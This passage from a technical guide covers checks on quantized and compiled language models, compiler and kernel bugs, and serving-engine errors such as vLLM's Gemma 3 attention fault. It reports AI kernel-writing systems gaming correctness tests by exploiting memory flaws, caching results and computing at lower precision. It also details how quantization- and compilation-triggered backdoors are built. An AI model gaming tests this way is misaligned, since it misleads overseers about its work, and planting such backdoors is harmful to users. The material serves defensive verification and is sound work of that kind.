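|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.1% | 2.2% | 6.0% | 4.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.9% | 5.6% | 17.7% | 2.8% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.5% | 3.4% | 21.1% | 10.5% |

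According to the abstract, perplexity rose by under 3% at four bits for all three models, but the paper's table shows this only for Mistral. Phi's perplexity rose by 10.5%, which would have warned anyone monitoring it, so the claim that standard metrics miss the change is strongest for Mistral. The runs used a temperature of 0.3, so some questions would have switched in a second set of 16-bit runs too. The 8-bit column suggests this noise is below one percentage point, much less than the changes at three bits.

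Bias also fell on some questions. Those that always drew the stereotypical answer at 16 bits drew it about 71% of the time at three bits. But the models had given far more unbiased answers than biased ones at 16 bits, so the overall share of stereotypical answers rose from 17.5% to 24.2%.

### Why some tests find no harm

Several tests found that models stayed about as safe after quantization. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports refusal rates for harmful requests of 88.9% at 16 bits, 89.7% in FP8 and 88.5% in NVFP4, while compliance with harmless requests changed by less than a percentage point. *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (2026) reports mostly small changes under AWQ, GPTQ and FP8. In one of the larger changes, GPTQ lowered a model's share of safe answers by 4.6 points, but the standard deviation between repeated runs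 was 3.5 points.

Precision explains part of the disagreement. Eight-bit weights did little harm in any of these studies, and they seem to have little effect on accuracy either. *The Effect of Quantization on Clinical Benchmarks* (2026) found negligible losses with 8-bit GPTQ, but substantial losses with 4-bit GPTQ that varied by model. At four bits, the model and quantization method matter more than the bit width. *Jagged Robustness* (Agnihotri, Xu and Vath, 2026) found that Qwen3-4B complied with 14.7% of harmful requests at 16 bits, 11.0% with 4-bit AWQ and 19.0% with a simpler 4-bit method. With 300 prompts, differences of this size could be chance. But the simpler method also raised the rate of deceptive answers in another test from 42.7% to 53.7%, which is harder to dismiss as chance.

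Studies also measure different things. The figures for Beam are overall rates, which would stay the same if some refusals turned into compliance and an equal number of compliant answers turned into refusals. Xu and colleagues count only refusals that turn into compliance, so their measure would detect that loss. The Beam report's benchmark runs also used different cache settings for each version, an FP8 cache for FP8 and a 16-bit cache for NVFP4. If the safety tests used the same settings, the NVFP4 result is not evidence of how the model behaves with a compressed cache.

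The scoring method can also create or hide an effect. Agnihotri and colleagues found that harmful compliance in the smaller Qwen3-1.7B rose from 56.7% to 77.6% at four bits. But 42% of the quantized model's answers were repetitive, compared with 3% of the original's, so some of the answers counted as compliant may have been nonsense. Kadadekar found that refusal rates for the same file could differ by 65 percentage points between a search for typical refusal phrases and a judge model.

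These results suggest that 8-bit weights are low-risk but still need testing. For 4-bit weights and compressed caches, results from one model do not reliably predict results from another.

### Models that become harmful when quantized

The changes described so far were all accidental. An attacker can also publish a model that behaves well at full precision but becomes harmful when somebody quantizes it. Quantization triggers the harmful behavior, as compilation does in the attack by Chen and colleagues.

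The attack is possible because many different weights round to the same value. With a scale of 0.1, every weight between 0.65 and 0.75 becomes 0.70. A model has billions of weights, and each can vary within such an interval, so an enormous number of full-precision models produce the same quantized file. These models don't all behave alike, because many small weight changes can together change a model's answers. An attacker can therefore look for a well-behaved model that rounds to a harmful one, and publish only the well-behaved one.

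Dardini, Stanzione and colleagues (2026), in *Quantization-Triggered Backdoors in Language Models*, prove that models that round to the same file can behave differently. They also built a translation model for military messages that never confused friend and foe in their full-precision tests. After quantization, it reversed them in up to 85% of cases. The messages were synthetic, which may have made the attack easier. Switching formats isn't a dependable defence, because how well an attack designed for one quantizer worked on another depended on the quantizer and the model as well as the number of bits.

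Rebuilding the quantized file doesn't help either, because an honest rebuild produces the same harmful file.

### The GGUF attack

The first attacks of this kind on language models worked only on simple rounding methods, where an attacker can calculate the exact interval of values that round to the same quantized weight. The k-quants in GGUF choose their scales by optimization, which makes that exact calculation infeasible. *Mind the Gap* (Egashira, Staab et al., 2025) showed that k-quants can still be attacked, because approximate intervals are enough.

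In the assumed threat model, the attacker can fine-tune a model, publish it and learn which formats people use, but can't alter the quantization software. Someone else quantizes the model honestly and uploads the result, as is common for GGUF, and users download that file.

The main experiments cover three models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters and nine formats, from two to six bits. For each harmful behaviour, the researchers trained one version of a model to work in all nine formats. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B:

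| Behaviour | Original, full precision | Attacked, full precision | Attacked, across nine formats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code with no detected security flaw | 71.5% | 100.0% | 11.3–44.4% |
| Answers that mention McDonald's | 0.1% | 0.9% | 23.9–85.9% |
| Harmless requests refused | 0.7% | 1.6% | 21.1–31.7% |

At full precision, the attacked models scored within half a point of the original on a general knowledge test, and the attacked code model looked safer than the original. A company that tested only the published weights would have had reason to choose the attacked code model over the original.

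Egashira and colleagues also used the attack to weaken refusals in four smaller models. Harmful prompts succeeded at most 14.7% of the time at full precision, but 75% to 94% of the time in the popular Q4_K_M format. With GPTQ and HQQ, two other widely used quantization methods, the attack still produced insecure code but hardly worked for inserting a chosen word.

Attackers who can't alter the weights have less power. Agnihotri and colleagues searched for a string of text that would make the 4-bit version of Qwen3-4B comply with requests that the 16-bit version refused. The string widened the gap in harmful compliance between the two versions from 8 to 14 points, but mostly by making the 16-bit version refuse more often.

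### Defences

The simplest defence is to add a little random noise to the weights before quantizing them, which moves some of them out of the intervals the attacker relied on. Egashira and colleagues found that noise with a standard deviation of 0.0001 restored normal code security in Llama 3.1 8B. Qwen2.5-3B needed 0.001, an amount that noticeably damaged Llama. They chose these levels by measuring how well the attack still worked, but a defender can't do that without knowing whether there is an attack.

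*ReQOR* (Seo, Park and Park, 2026) compared noise with four newer defences. In one attack on Qwen2.5-3B's refusals, harmful prompts succeeded 88% of the time with no defence, 33% with the smaller amount of noise and 0.2% with the larger. The paper's own method, also called ReQOR, reduced the rate to zero. It compares each layer's quantized and full-precision results on harmless text and adds back the differences that matter most. A compact version reduced the rate to 2.4% and used about 3% more memory.

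The larger amount of noise did nearly as well as ReQOR in many of these tests, though it lowered one model's score on a knowledge test by almost 3 points. ReQOR has a clearer advantage against a different attack, which plants outliers, like the 7.0 in the earlier example, to make other weights round to zero. The existing defences largely failed against that attack. Noise can also fail on image classifiers. *Quantization as a Malicious Task* (2026) reports that one attack on a 4-bit classifier still succeeded 93% of the time after noise was added, while an older defence that adjusts the rounding cut the success rate to 1.5%.

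ReQOR uses the full-precision model as its standard, so it can't remove harmful behaviour that model already has. The quantized model still needs testing, whichever of the defences is used.

Testing the quantized model is more promising against the attacks above than against ordinary backdoors, because the harmful behaviour appears in response to normal requests. If 24% of answers contain an inserted brand name, the chance that 50 answers contain none is about one in a million. The tester still has to read the answers, because the attack might not lower a correctness score. But an attacker could make the behaviour depend on both quantization and a secret phrase, and a finite test would probably miss it.

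### An acceptance procedure

Suppose the customer-service company wants to serve a 4-bit file with an FP8 cache. It should test this exact combination.

1. Record the hash of the quantized file, the versions of the quantizer and inference engine, the type of GPU, and the precise cache format, such as e4m3. Rerun the quantizer on the signed original and compare the hashes.
2. Run the original with a 16-bit cache and the candidate with its production cache. Use temperature 0 and deterministic kernels for both. Run the original twice to confirm that the noise floor is zero.
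3. Give both models the same requests and compare the answers one by one, not just the totals.
4. Repeat the safety tests several times at the temperature customers will get, because temperature 0 shows only one possible answer per request.

The company can start with these limits for the comparison at temperature 0. They are judgements based on the results above, and a company whose mistakes could injure someone should set stricter ones.

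| Test | Accept if | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 200 real conversations, including the longest | Average total variation is at most 0.1 | Above this, more than about one first choice in ten changes |
| 2,000 questions about the company's work | Accuracy falls by at most 2 points | If 10% of answers flip at random, chance moves the score by about 0.7 points |
| The answers that turned wrong | They aren't concentrated in one kind of request | A stable average can hide a failure on, say, refunds |
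| 500 harmful requests that the original refuses | The candidate answers at most 5 | The true loss is then probably below about 2%; the known failures lost 7% or more |
| 500 harmless requests that the original answers | The candidate refuses at most 10 | The GGUF attack caused refusals of 21% or more |
| 50 ordinary requests, read side by side | No unexplained new content appears | An inserted message may not affect any score |

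A total variation above the limit is a reason to investigate but doesn't prove a fault, since some sound 4-bit files exceed it. For 8-bit weights, the company should expect a much lower value and look into anything near 0.1.

The limit for lost refusals is much stricter than Kadadekar's 10-point threshold, which was meant to identify clear failures and would let a model lose one refusal in ten if used as an acceptance rule. If quantization removed 7.1% of refusals, as the e4m3 cache did for Qwen2.5-7B, a test with 20 prompts would show no loss 23% of the time. A test with 500 prompts would show about 35 lost refusals. A person should read every answer that changed from refusal to compliance, since the judge may have misclassified nonsense as help.

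If the candidate fails, the company should first restore the 16-bit cache and rerun the failed test. If the model passes, the cache was the cause, and the company can try a more precise cache format or protect the sensitive layers. If it still fails, the weights need a more precise format or a different quantization method. The company has to repeat the whole procedure after any of these fixes, and after any later change to the file, the engine or the cache setting.

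## Checking a compiled model and its kernels

After the customer-service company accepts a quantized file, it usually compiles the model for the GPU that will serve it. Quantization has already changed the weights, and compilation then changes how the program groups and orders the calculations that use them. The compiler may contain a bug, or someone may have tampered with it. Even if the compiler works correctly, an attacker may have built the model to misbehave only after it is compiled.

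### Operator fusion

A deep learning compiler reads a model as a graph of operations, such as matrix multiplications and additions. It converts the graph to its own format, rewrites it into a faster graph that should be equivalent, and generates kernels for the chosen chip. Widely used examples are PyTorch's compiler, TVM, ONNX Runtime and NVIDIA's TensorRT.

Operator fusion is one of these rewrites. Suppose a model performs two additions in a row on a large tensor. Without fusion, one kernel reads the tensor from GPU memory, does the first addition and writes the result back. A second kernel reads that result, does the second addition and writes the final result. A fused kernel reads once, does both additions and writes once. This halves the memory traffic, which often takes longer than the arithmetic.

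Fusion can also remove a rounding step. Suppose the model stores its values in bf16, adds 1 to 256 and then subtracts 256. If two separate kernels do this, the first has to store 257, which bf16 rounds to 256, so the second returns 0. A fused kernel can keep 257 in fp32 and return 1, which is more accurate but not bitwise equal to the original result. Compilers also merge constants in advance and reorder sums. A checker therefore needs to compare the compiled and uncompiled models within a tolerance, because a bitwise comparison usually fails even when the compiler is working correctly.

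### Bugs that fuzzers find

In 2025, a bug in Google's XLA compiler affected some of Claude's answers. Researchers look for compiler bugs by fuzzing, which means running a program on many generated inputs. For a compiler like XLA, each input is a whole model.

*NNSmith* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2022) describes a fuzzer that builds random models one operation at a time, using a solver to ensure neighbouring operations fit together. It then compares the compiled model's results with those of a reference implementation. In seven months it found 72 new bugs in TVM, ONNX Runtime, TensorRT and the PyTorch tool that exports models to them, of which 55 caused crashes or errors and 17 gave wrong results. In one bug, TVM cancelled a division against a multiplication even though the division rounded down, so an expression like ⌊5/2⌋ × 2 would give 5 instead of 4.

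Comparing the results can produce false alarms, because two correct programs may treat infinities and NaNs differently. With PyTorch's default weights, 56.8% of random models with 20 operations produced one of these values somewhere, so NNSmith searches for weights and inputs that avoid them. Rounding can also cause false alarms. If one version computes 1 and the other 0.9999999, and the next operation rounds down, the results are 1 and 0. Liu and colleagues used a high tolerance to limit such alarms, so their fuzzer could miss small errors.

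A comparison also can't reveal a fault that both versions share. *LLM-Powered Silent Bug Fuzzing in Deep Learning Libraries* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) presents TransFuzz, which uses language models to adapt old bug reports to similar functions. TransFuzz found 31 silent bugs in PyTorch, 23 of them more than three years old. Comparing CPU and GPU results would have missed 30 of the 31 (see the fourth section).

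This doesn't mean that CPU-GPU comparison misses 97% of numerical errors in compiled models. Zhang and colleagues classed only four of the bugs as wrong outputs, one as a wrong gradient and one as a difference between compiled and uncompiled code. Seven were misleading messages, and 14 were functions that didn't work as expected, including several that set the random seed in compiled programs. Earlier fuzzers had relied on CPU-GPU comparison, so many of the bugs it can catch had probably been fixed already.

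Some bugs appear only after the compiler has handled an earlier call. Compilers save the code they generate and reuse it when certain conditions hold. If a condition is missing, old code runs where new code is needed. In one PyTorch bug, a program added 6 and 3 and correctly got 9, then called a different function to multiply them and got 9 again instead of 18. *Stateful Testing for Deep Learning Compilers* (Ge, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reports 117 bugs in four frameworks, 35 of which depended on earlier calls. The researchers identify these by comparing the results of the same call when it is uncompiled, freshly compiled, and compiled with the saved state from earlier calls.

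Ge and colleagues also studied 26 published bug reports. In one, a compiled PyTorch model kept using its old weights after someone loaded new ones. A signature check wouldn't catch this, because the file on disk is the approved one even though the outputs come from the old weights. In another, the outputs were correct but the gradients were missing, so comparing outputs alone would have missed the bug.

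### A malicious compiler

*ImpNet* (Clifford, Shumailov and colleagues, 2022) is the closest machine-learning counterpart to Thompson's compiler attack. It assumes an attacker who controls the compiler, or just the part that handles one type of chip. While compiling a model, the compiler adds operations that check for a trigger and change the output if it is present. In tests on image and text models, the trigger always worked, and inputs without it gave the same outputs as before.

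Checks on earlier stages can't find this backdoor, because it isn't in the data, the weights or the model's architecture. Retraining doesn't remove it either, because the compiler adds it again the next time it compiles the model. *ML models must also think about trusting trust*, a short post by the researchers on Light Blue Touchpaper, compares the attack to Thompson's. Unlike Thompson's, the published attack infects models but not later copies of the compiler, so rebuilding the compiler from clean source with clean tools removes it.

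The attacker could distribute an already compiled model or a tampered compiler binary, or contribute malicious code to an open-source compiler. A company can block the first two routes by compiling the model itself, with a compiler that independent parties have rebuilt. Blocking the third requires someone to read the contributed code, because every rebuild from that source will include it.

Testing is unlikely to find the trigger. The text trigger doesn't occur anywhere in Wikipedia, so ordinary text won't contain it by accident. Clifford and colleagues calculate that someone who already knew the style of trigger would still face 300 bits of uncertainty for images and 22 for text. No search can cover 2³⁰⁰ possibilities, but a tester could try all 2²² (about 4.2 million) on a small text classifier. So the text trigger is safe from such a search mainly because the tester doesn't know its style,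 although an attacker could also choose a longer trigger.

### An honest compiler and a crafted model

Chen and colleagues showed that an attacker can backdoor a compiled model without tampering with the compiler. The attacker expects victims to use a particular compiler and trains the model so that a rounding difference introduced by compilation changes the decision when a trigger is present, but is too small to affect ordinary inputs. The attacker then publishes the model. A victim tests it, finds nothing wrong and compiles it with official software.

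The main experiments covered 36 combinations of six image classifiers, three compilers, and two processors (a CPU and a GPU). Before compilation, the trigger produced the attacker's chosen label 0.6–10.8% of the time, roughly the rate expected by chance. After compilation, it did so 96.6–100% of the time, which the abstract rounds to 100%. On inputs without the trigger, the compiled and uncompiled models made the same decision at least 99.9% of the time. Four backdoor detectors, run on the models before compilation, rated them about as normal as clean models.

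The attack also worked with TensorRT and on two small language models, BERT and RoBERTa, used as classifiers, but the researchers didn't test models that generate text. In another experiment, they made the trigger work 99.8% of the time with PyTorch's compiler on a GPU but no more often than chance in five other combinations of compiler and chip. A company that tested on CPUs and deployed on GPUs could therefore miss the backdoor even if it knew the trigger.

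Further training weakened the backdoor. In three classifiers, the trigger's success rate fell from about 100% to 24%, 18% and 5%, compared with about 10%, 10% and 1% for clean models. The customer-service company's own training might also weaken such a backdoor, but the company couldn't count on that training to remove it.

### Are natural triggers backdoors?

Chen and colleagues also claim that 31 of 100 popular models on Hugging Face have "natural triggers", which change the model's decision after compilation even though nobody planted them. These triggers depend on near-ties between a classifier's top two scores. If the scores differ by only a millionth, the tiny rounding errors from compilation can reverse their order. On a typical photograph the scores might be 3 apart, and the same rounding errors would have no effect on the decision.

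The researchers created near-ties by adjusting the pixels of 100 photographs until a model's top two scores were almost equal. They then checked whether PyTorch's compiler changed the model's decision on a GPU. When it did, they kept replacing the least important pixels with random values as long as the decision still changed in more than 80% of attempts. They called the remaining pixels the trigger.

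"Compilation-sensitive inputs" would be a more accurate name for these cases than "backdoors". In an ordinary backdoor, an attacker plants a trigger that works when added to almost any input and produces an output the attacker chose. Here nobody planted anything, and the compiled model only swaps two labels that the original rated almost equally. The triggers are also very large. In one example, 25,373 pixels could vary, so if the image had the usual 224 × 224 pixels, the trigger was the other half of the picture. Someone who can alter half a picture has easier ways to mislead a classifier.

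The experiment does show that compilation can change the decisions of widely used models on inputs found by deliberate search. The figure of 31 needs independent replication because it comes from one compiler. It is also surprising that the effect survived when thousands of pixels became random, since such changes would normally move the scores far more than compilation does and should break the tie.

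A chat model reaches near-ties without any search, because it chooses among many tokens thousands of times in a long answer. Yuan and colleagues showed experimentally that one changed token can alter everything after it. Some of the compiled model's answers will therefore differ from the original model's at temperature 0, even if the compiler has no bug.

### What testing can't rule out

If the original and compiled models make the same decisions on 100 random inputs, we can be 95% confident that they disagree on no more than about 3% of inputs. For n inputs the limit is about 3/n, so lowering it to one in a million would take about three million inputs. The limit doesn't cover triggers that an attacker chose, and the crafted models could also pass the 100-input test.

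Goldwasser and colleagues proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (see the first section) that smarter testing can't solve the problem in general. Their main result assumes that secure digital signatures exist, that the tester has realistic computing power, and that the tester can only send inputs and read outputs. The attacker can start from any classifier and make it misbehave only on inputs that contain a valid signature. To find such an input without the private key, the tester would have to forge a signature.

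A tester who can inspect the model might still notice the operations that check the signature. The second result rules this out for certain simple models, assuming that a mathematical problem related to those behind post-quantum cryptography is hard to solve.

### Kernels written by AI

Language models now also write kernels, and their developers usually accept a kernel if it runs fast and its outputs are close to PyTorch's on a few random inputs. A system that optimizes for this test may learn to exploit it.

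In February 2025 Sakana AI presented the AI CUDA Engineer, a system that wrote kernels it said were 10 to 100 times faster than PyTorch. According to Clark (2025) in *Import AI 401*, an outside user examined some of the kernels and found that the system had exploited a memory flaw in the test program. The company admitted that this had let the system avoid the correctness check "in a number of cases" (quoted in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*, 2025).

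Sakana's researchers then built a stricter benchmark. *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (Lange, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes kernels that passed KernelBench, the standard benchmark, with false speedups of 50 to 120 times. When the researchers excluded tasks with known loopholes, their own system's average speedup on KernelBench fell from 3.13 times to 1.49 times.

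Some cheating doesn't make a model less accurate. Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1* and *Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation* (2026) both describe submissions that call the existing operation, which gives the right answer at the usual speed. Other tricks change the results. *SOL-ExecBench* (2026) rejected 589 submissions, 14.5% of the total. The most common trick, used in 259 kernels, was to calculate in a less precise format and convert the result back. Another 67 stored correct results during the accuracy check and returned them during the speed test.

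Loose tests also accept faulty kernels that nobody designed to cheat. In *A Contract-Grade Verifier for LLM-Generated GPU Kernels*, Shah and Shrestha (2026) audited 2,638 AI-written kernels that had passed their creators' own test.

| Checks counted | Kernels that fail | Without the infinity and NaN check |
|---|---|---|
| All checks | 62.1% | 42.9% |
| Checks that involve no tolerance | 39.5% | 8.7% |

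The infinity and NaN check makes a large difference because many kernels return an ordinary number where PyTorch returns infinity or NaN. This is dangerous in training, where the framework uses those values to detect that a step has gone wrong. It may not matter in a served model that never produces them. The kernels came from a collection meant for teaching models to write kernels, so the percentages don't describe kernels in production.

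The audit's tolerances were much tighter than usual. For a sum of N terms, Shah and Shrestha allowed an error of about 4ε√N times the size of the values, where ε is the format's relative precision. For 4,096 terms in fp32, this is about 0.00003, whereas KernelBench commonly allows 0.01.

Tests are more reliable when they are hidden from the kernel's author. *ForgeKernel* (2026) reports that its AI-written kernels passed all 1,060 standard cases of a benchmark but failed 55 of 4,240 hidden ones. Hidden tests still miss some cheating. *KernelBench-Verified* (2026) audited 453 kernels that had passed hidden tests and beaten PyTorch's speed, and confirmed cheating in six. A proof would cover untested inputs, but current methods are limited. According to *LARK* (2026), the verifier ProofWright can prove equivalence only for kernels that process each tensor element separately.

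### Matching every bit, then relaxing the rule

*ForgeTrain* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) applied a much stricter test to whole training frameworks written by AI agents. The agent first had to exactly match the activations, gradients, optimizer states and other values recorded from a trusted framework, such as Megatron-LM. The recorded cases included gradient overflow and the first step after resuming from a checkpoint. Requiring an exact match exposes errors that cancel out in the loss and shows which tensor went wrong first.

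The engine that passed this test on eight GPUs ran at only about 80% of Megatron-LM's speed. The agent could then merge operations and reorder sums, as long as training quality stayed about the same. The final engines used the hardware 4.7–33.2% more efficiently than the frameworks they replaced, but no longer matched them bit for bit.

The bitwise result therefore doesn't apply to the fast engines. He and colleagues checked those by their loss, gradient size and benchmark scores, which can miss faults, as the fourth section showed. For a one-billion-parameter model, the final losses were 1.3227 and 1.3226, and the average benchmark score differed by 0.7 points. But the new engine's model scored 4.7 points lower on a reasoning test and 3.5 points higher on a coding test. These differences may be due to chance, but a small fault could also produce them. Comparing each fast engine's gradients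 with those of the bitwise version, within a measured noise floor, would be a stronger check.

ForgeTrain also limits cheating. While the agent is building the engine, it can't edit the tests or the reference results, and a second agent looks for faked measurements. But an agent writes the tests, so a person should review them before the system locks them.

### Accepting a compiled model

The customer-service company can use the following procedure. The numerical limits are judgements, not results of the studies above.

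1. Install the compiler by hash, preferably from an independently reproduced build. Record its version and options, the type of GPU, and every kernel that didn't come with the compiler. Turn off any feature that chooses kernels by timing them, compile on two separate machines, and compare the generated code bit by bit.
2. Test each new kernel on its own against a slow fp32 version. Use the tensor sizes that occur in production, some unusual sizes, very large and very small values, infinities and NaNs. Run each case five times and require identical bits. Keep some tests hidden from whoever wrote the kernel, whether a person or an AI.
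3. Run the compiled and uncompiled models on 3,000 real conversations, using the production GPU for both. Give both models the same preceding tokens at every position, so that one changed token doesn't affect the rest of the comparison. Measure the noise floor as the difference between the uncompiled model's logits in bf16 and in fp32. Investigate any difference more than four times that large, which is the multiple that Wen and colleagues use for gradients.
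4. Examine every position where the most likely token changed. If the original logits of the two tokens were more than twice the limit from step 3 apart, the change indicates a fault.
5. Send short and long requests in varying order and batch sizes, load a different set of weights, and repeat some earlier requests. Compare the answers with those from a newly started process using the same weights. In production, restart the process whenever the weights change.
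6. Insert known faults into a copy, such as an old set of weights or a missing addition, and confirm that the comparison fails. Wen and colleagues test some of their own checks in this way.
7. Repeat the safety tests from the previous section on the compiled model, with the same compiler options and type of GPU that customers' requests will use.

If all 3,000 conversations pass, an accidental fault probably affects fewer than one in 1,000 similar requests. The company can't use this procedure to clear a model from a publisher it doesn't trust, because a crafted model could pass every step. Running that model uncompiled would avoid the attack that Chen and colleagues describe, but the model would run more slowly and any backdoor already active in the weights would remain. A model whose origin the company can verify is safer.

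## Testing a serving engine against a reference implementation

The previous section's comparison of compiled and uncompiled models can run inside a single inference engine, so it won't reveal an engine error that affects both. Plumbline's export check would miss such an error too, because it runs one engine on two sets of weights. To test the engine, the customer-service company needs a second implementation of the model. For open models, this is usually the one in Hugging Face's Transformers library, which is slower and simpler than vLLM or SGLang.

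### What an engine does differently

Attention uses three sets of vectors, called queries, keys and values. The Transformers library usually computes them with three separate matrix multiplications. vLLM's code for Gemma 3 instead multiplies by one larger matrix and splits the result into queries, keys and values.

The serving engine and the reference implementation also organise memory differently. Simple reference code keeps a request's KV cache in one piece. vLLM divides it into small blocks that can lie anywhere in GPU memory, and keeps a table of which block holds which tokens. If the table is wrong, attention reads the keys and values of the wrong tokens, but the model still produces an answer. The engine also processes many requests in one batch, which can change the rounding (see the section on reinforcement learning), and replays recorded sequences of GPU operations to save time.

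Some of the engine's work happens outside the model. When an application sends vLLM a list of messages, vLLM applies the chat template and converts the text into tokens. After the model generates text, vLLM converts it into structured output such as a tool call, which is a request for other software to do something like look up an order.

### Ninety silent errors

Gu and colleagues collected 90 silent errors from public bug reports, 48 in vLLM and 42 in SGLang. They analysed the 70 errors whose reports developers had closed.

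| Cause | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The engine's own logic | 30.6% | A fault in recording GPU operations for replay |
| The model's definition or settings | 25.5% | A wrong parameter or chat template |
| Kernels | 24.5% | A faulty attention kernel |
| Numerical precision alone | 19.4% | A running total kept in bf16 |

These shares don't correspond to whole numbers of errors out of 70, but they fit a total of 98, so some errors were probably counted under more than one cause.

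The most common symptom, at 43.8%, was fluent text that scored worse on benchmarks. Other errors produced gibberish, endless repetition, malformed output, or different answers to identical inputs. It is hard to tell from a lower score which of the four causes is responsible. In over 60% of cases, developers switched settings on and off to narrow the search, and in about half they compared the engine with another framework by hand.

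*A First Look at Bugs in LLM Inference Engines* (2025) classified 929 bugs of all kinds and found that symptoms and causes followed similar patterns across engines. An error in one engine is therefore a reason to test the others. The study covers only bugs that somebody noticed and reported, so it can't show how many went unreported.

### The Gemma 3 attention bug

Gemma 3 has two kinds of attention layer. A local layer attends only to the most recent tokens, called a sliding window, while a global layer attends to the whole text. The *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) describes a pattern of five local layers for every global one. Local layers save memory because the engine doesn't need to keep their keys and values for tokens outside the window. The model uses its global layers to retrieve information from further back.

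vLLM applied the sliding window to every layer. Suppose a customer gives an order number early in a long conversation, and by the end it lies outside the window. Normally one layer in six could still read it directly. With the bug, no layer could, and the information could reach the answer only if tokens in between had passed it along.

Gu and colleagues show the effect on a word problem about a sandwich order. The Transformers version correctly answered $29. The vLLM version worked out the right cost for each item ($15, $3 and $2), but then added 15 + 15 + 15 and got $100, which doesn't follow from its own figures. The drop of nearly 30% on the HellaSwag test, mentioned in the first section, was easy to see, but developers needed three months to find the cause.

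Short prompts would not have exposed this bug, because a window longer than the prompt excludes no tokens. Testing an engine therefore requires prompts longer than any window the model uses.

The pattern of layers also affects how the model encodes token positions, because local and global layers use different settings. One version of vLLM's Gemma 3 code works out each layer's type by counting. A later version reads the type from the model's configuration file, so the engine and the reference are less likely to disagree.

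### Comparing activations

The alternative to guessing from the answers is to compare activations, the model's intermediate values. Gu and colleagues' system, Ekka, automates the comparison. A developer can also do it by hand:

1. Let each program format and tokenize the same conversation, and require identical token IDs. Then run both models on those IDs, using a prompt that produces the error.
2. Match the components of the two programs. One component may correspond to several, as with vLLM's merged matrix for queries, keys and values.
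3. Align the activations so that corresponding numbers are in the same positions.
4. Measure the difference at each component, in the order in which the components run.
5. Find the first component after which the difference stays large.

Matching components by name is unreliable in step 2. Both frameworks have a component named RotaryEmbedding, but the one in Transformers calculates the sines and cosines for encoding positions, while the one in vLLM uses them to rotate the queries and keys. Ekka therefore has a language-model agent read the code to match components. A separate program rejects matches to components that don't exist and requires the agent to explain every component it leaves unmatched.

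Step 3 is the hardest to automate. For this step, the agent writes a short program. In one example, Transformers produces 1,024 numbers per token for queries and 512 each for keys and values, and the program joins them into one row of 2,048 to match how vLLM stores them. In a test on nine bugs, Ekka found the fault on the first attempt 84% of the time, but only 39% without its alignment tools and library of past examples.

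### The error ratio

Rounding differences vary between components and tend to grow from layer to layer, so a fixed limit would either raise false alarms in late layers or miss faults in early ones. Gu and colleagues instead compare the engine's error with the error that low precision causes in the reference:

R = ‖X_T − Y_R‖₂ / (‖X_R − Y_R‖₂ + ε)

X_T is the engine's low-precision output, X_R is the reference's low-precision output, and Y_R is the reference's full-precision output, normally in fp32. ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero.

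Suppose a component returns two numbers, and the reference gives (0.100, 0.200) in fp32 and (0.103, 0.196) in bf16. The differences are 0.003 and −0.004, so the reference's bf16 error has a length of √(0.003² + 0.004²) = 0.005. If the engine returns (0.096, 0.203), its error is also 0.005, and the ratio of its error to the reference's is 1. Its output differs from the reference's bf16 output but is equally close to the fp32 output. If the engine returns (0.130, 0.240), its error is 0.05 and the ratio is 10, which is too large for ordinary rounding. In a later layer where the reference's bf16 error was 0.05, the same deviation would give a ratio of 1.

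Ekka flags a ratio above 1.5 as suspicious. On three models known to work correctly, the median ratio was between 0.86 and 1.09, and 99% of ratios were at or below 1.41. Ratios below 1 mean the engine was slightly more accurate than the reference. In nine known bugs, the faulty component's ratio ranged from 3.13 to 1,093.75. The ratio for the Gemma 3 attention operation was 17.

A single high ratio isn't enough to identify a fault, because the agent may have misaligned two tensors. Suppose successive components have ratios of 0.9, 1.0, 6.2, 1.1, 0.9, 17.0, 14.1 and 12.8. The 6.2 is probably an alignment mistake, since the ratio returns to normal at the next component, and the error from a real fault would have carried into later components. The ratios stay high after the 17.0, so that component is the most likely source of a fault.

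The ratio does not reveal precision errors that the engine shares with the reference. If both programs keep a long running total in bf16, the numerator and denominator grow together and the ratio stays near 1. Comparing the reference's bf16 and fp32 outputs directly would expose the problem.

When both programs can run in fp32, a fixed error limit works well enough for a simple regression test. *Undercurrent* (2026) describes a library that reads activations from running models. Before each release, its developers build a tiny Llama and a tiny GPT-2 with random weights and run them in Transformers and vLLM. The activations after the first and last layers must agree to within 0.1%, whereas reading the wrong tensor would give an error of around 100%. The test can't expose errors in loading real weights or in low-precision kernels.

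### How often Ekka finds the fault

Gu and colleagues tested Ekka on 17 real bugs, 12 from their study and five reported later. A run counted as a success if the faulty component was among the top three suspects. Ekka succeeded on 80% of first attempts and found 88% of the bugs at least once in five attempts. On first attempts, it beat two general coding agents, Mini-SWE-Agent by 28 percentage points and OpenCode by 34. The average cost was about $30 per bug.

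The 80% figure comes from a favourable set of bugs. All 17 were in the model's code or its kernels, and the researchers could reproduce them on their own machines. They excluded 24 similar bugs, mostly because the model was too large or the fault needed hardware they didn't have. Ekka is less suited to faults in scheduling or concurrency, which may not produce the same activations twice.

The comparison with coding agents is also dated, because all three systems used Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model that newer ones have overtaken. When the researchers switched to a weaker model, Ekka's first-attempt lead over Mini-SWE-Agent grew from 24 to 36 points on nine of the bugs. This suggests that stronger models may need less of Ekka's structure, though nobody has published a test of this.

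Ekka also diagnosed four open bugs, and developers confirmed all of them. vLLM omitted the beginning-of-text token for Gemma 3 and recorded GPU operations incorrectly for a speech recognition model. SGLang had a faulty attention kernel for Qwen 2 and a wrong normalization step in an image generator. The Qwen 2 bug is also one of the 17 in the benchmark, so these four diagnoses aren't entirely separate evidence from the benchmark results.

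### Checking equivalence across frameworks

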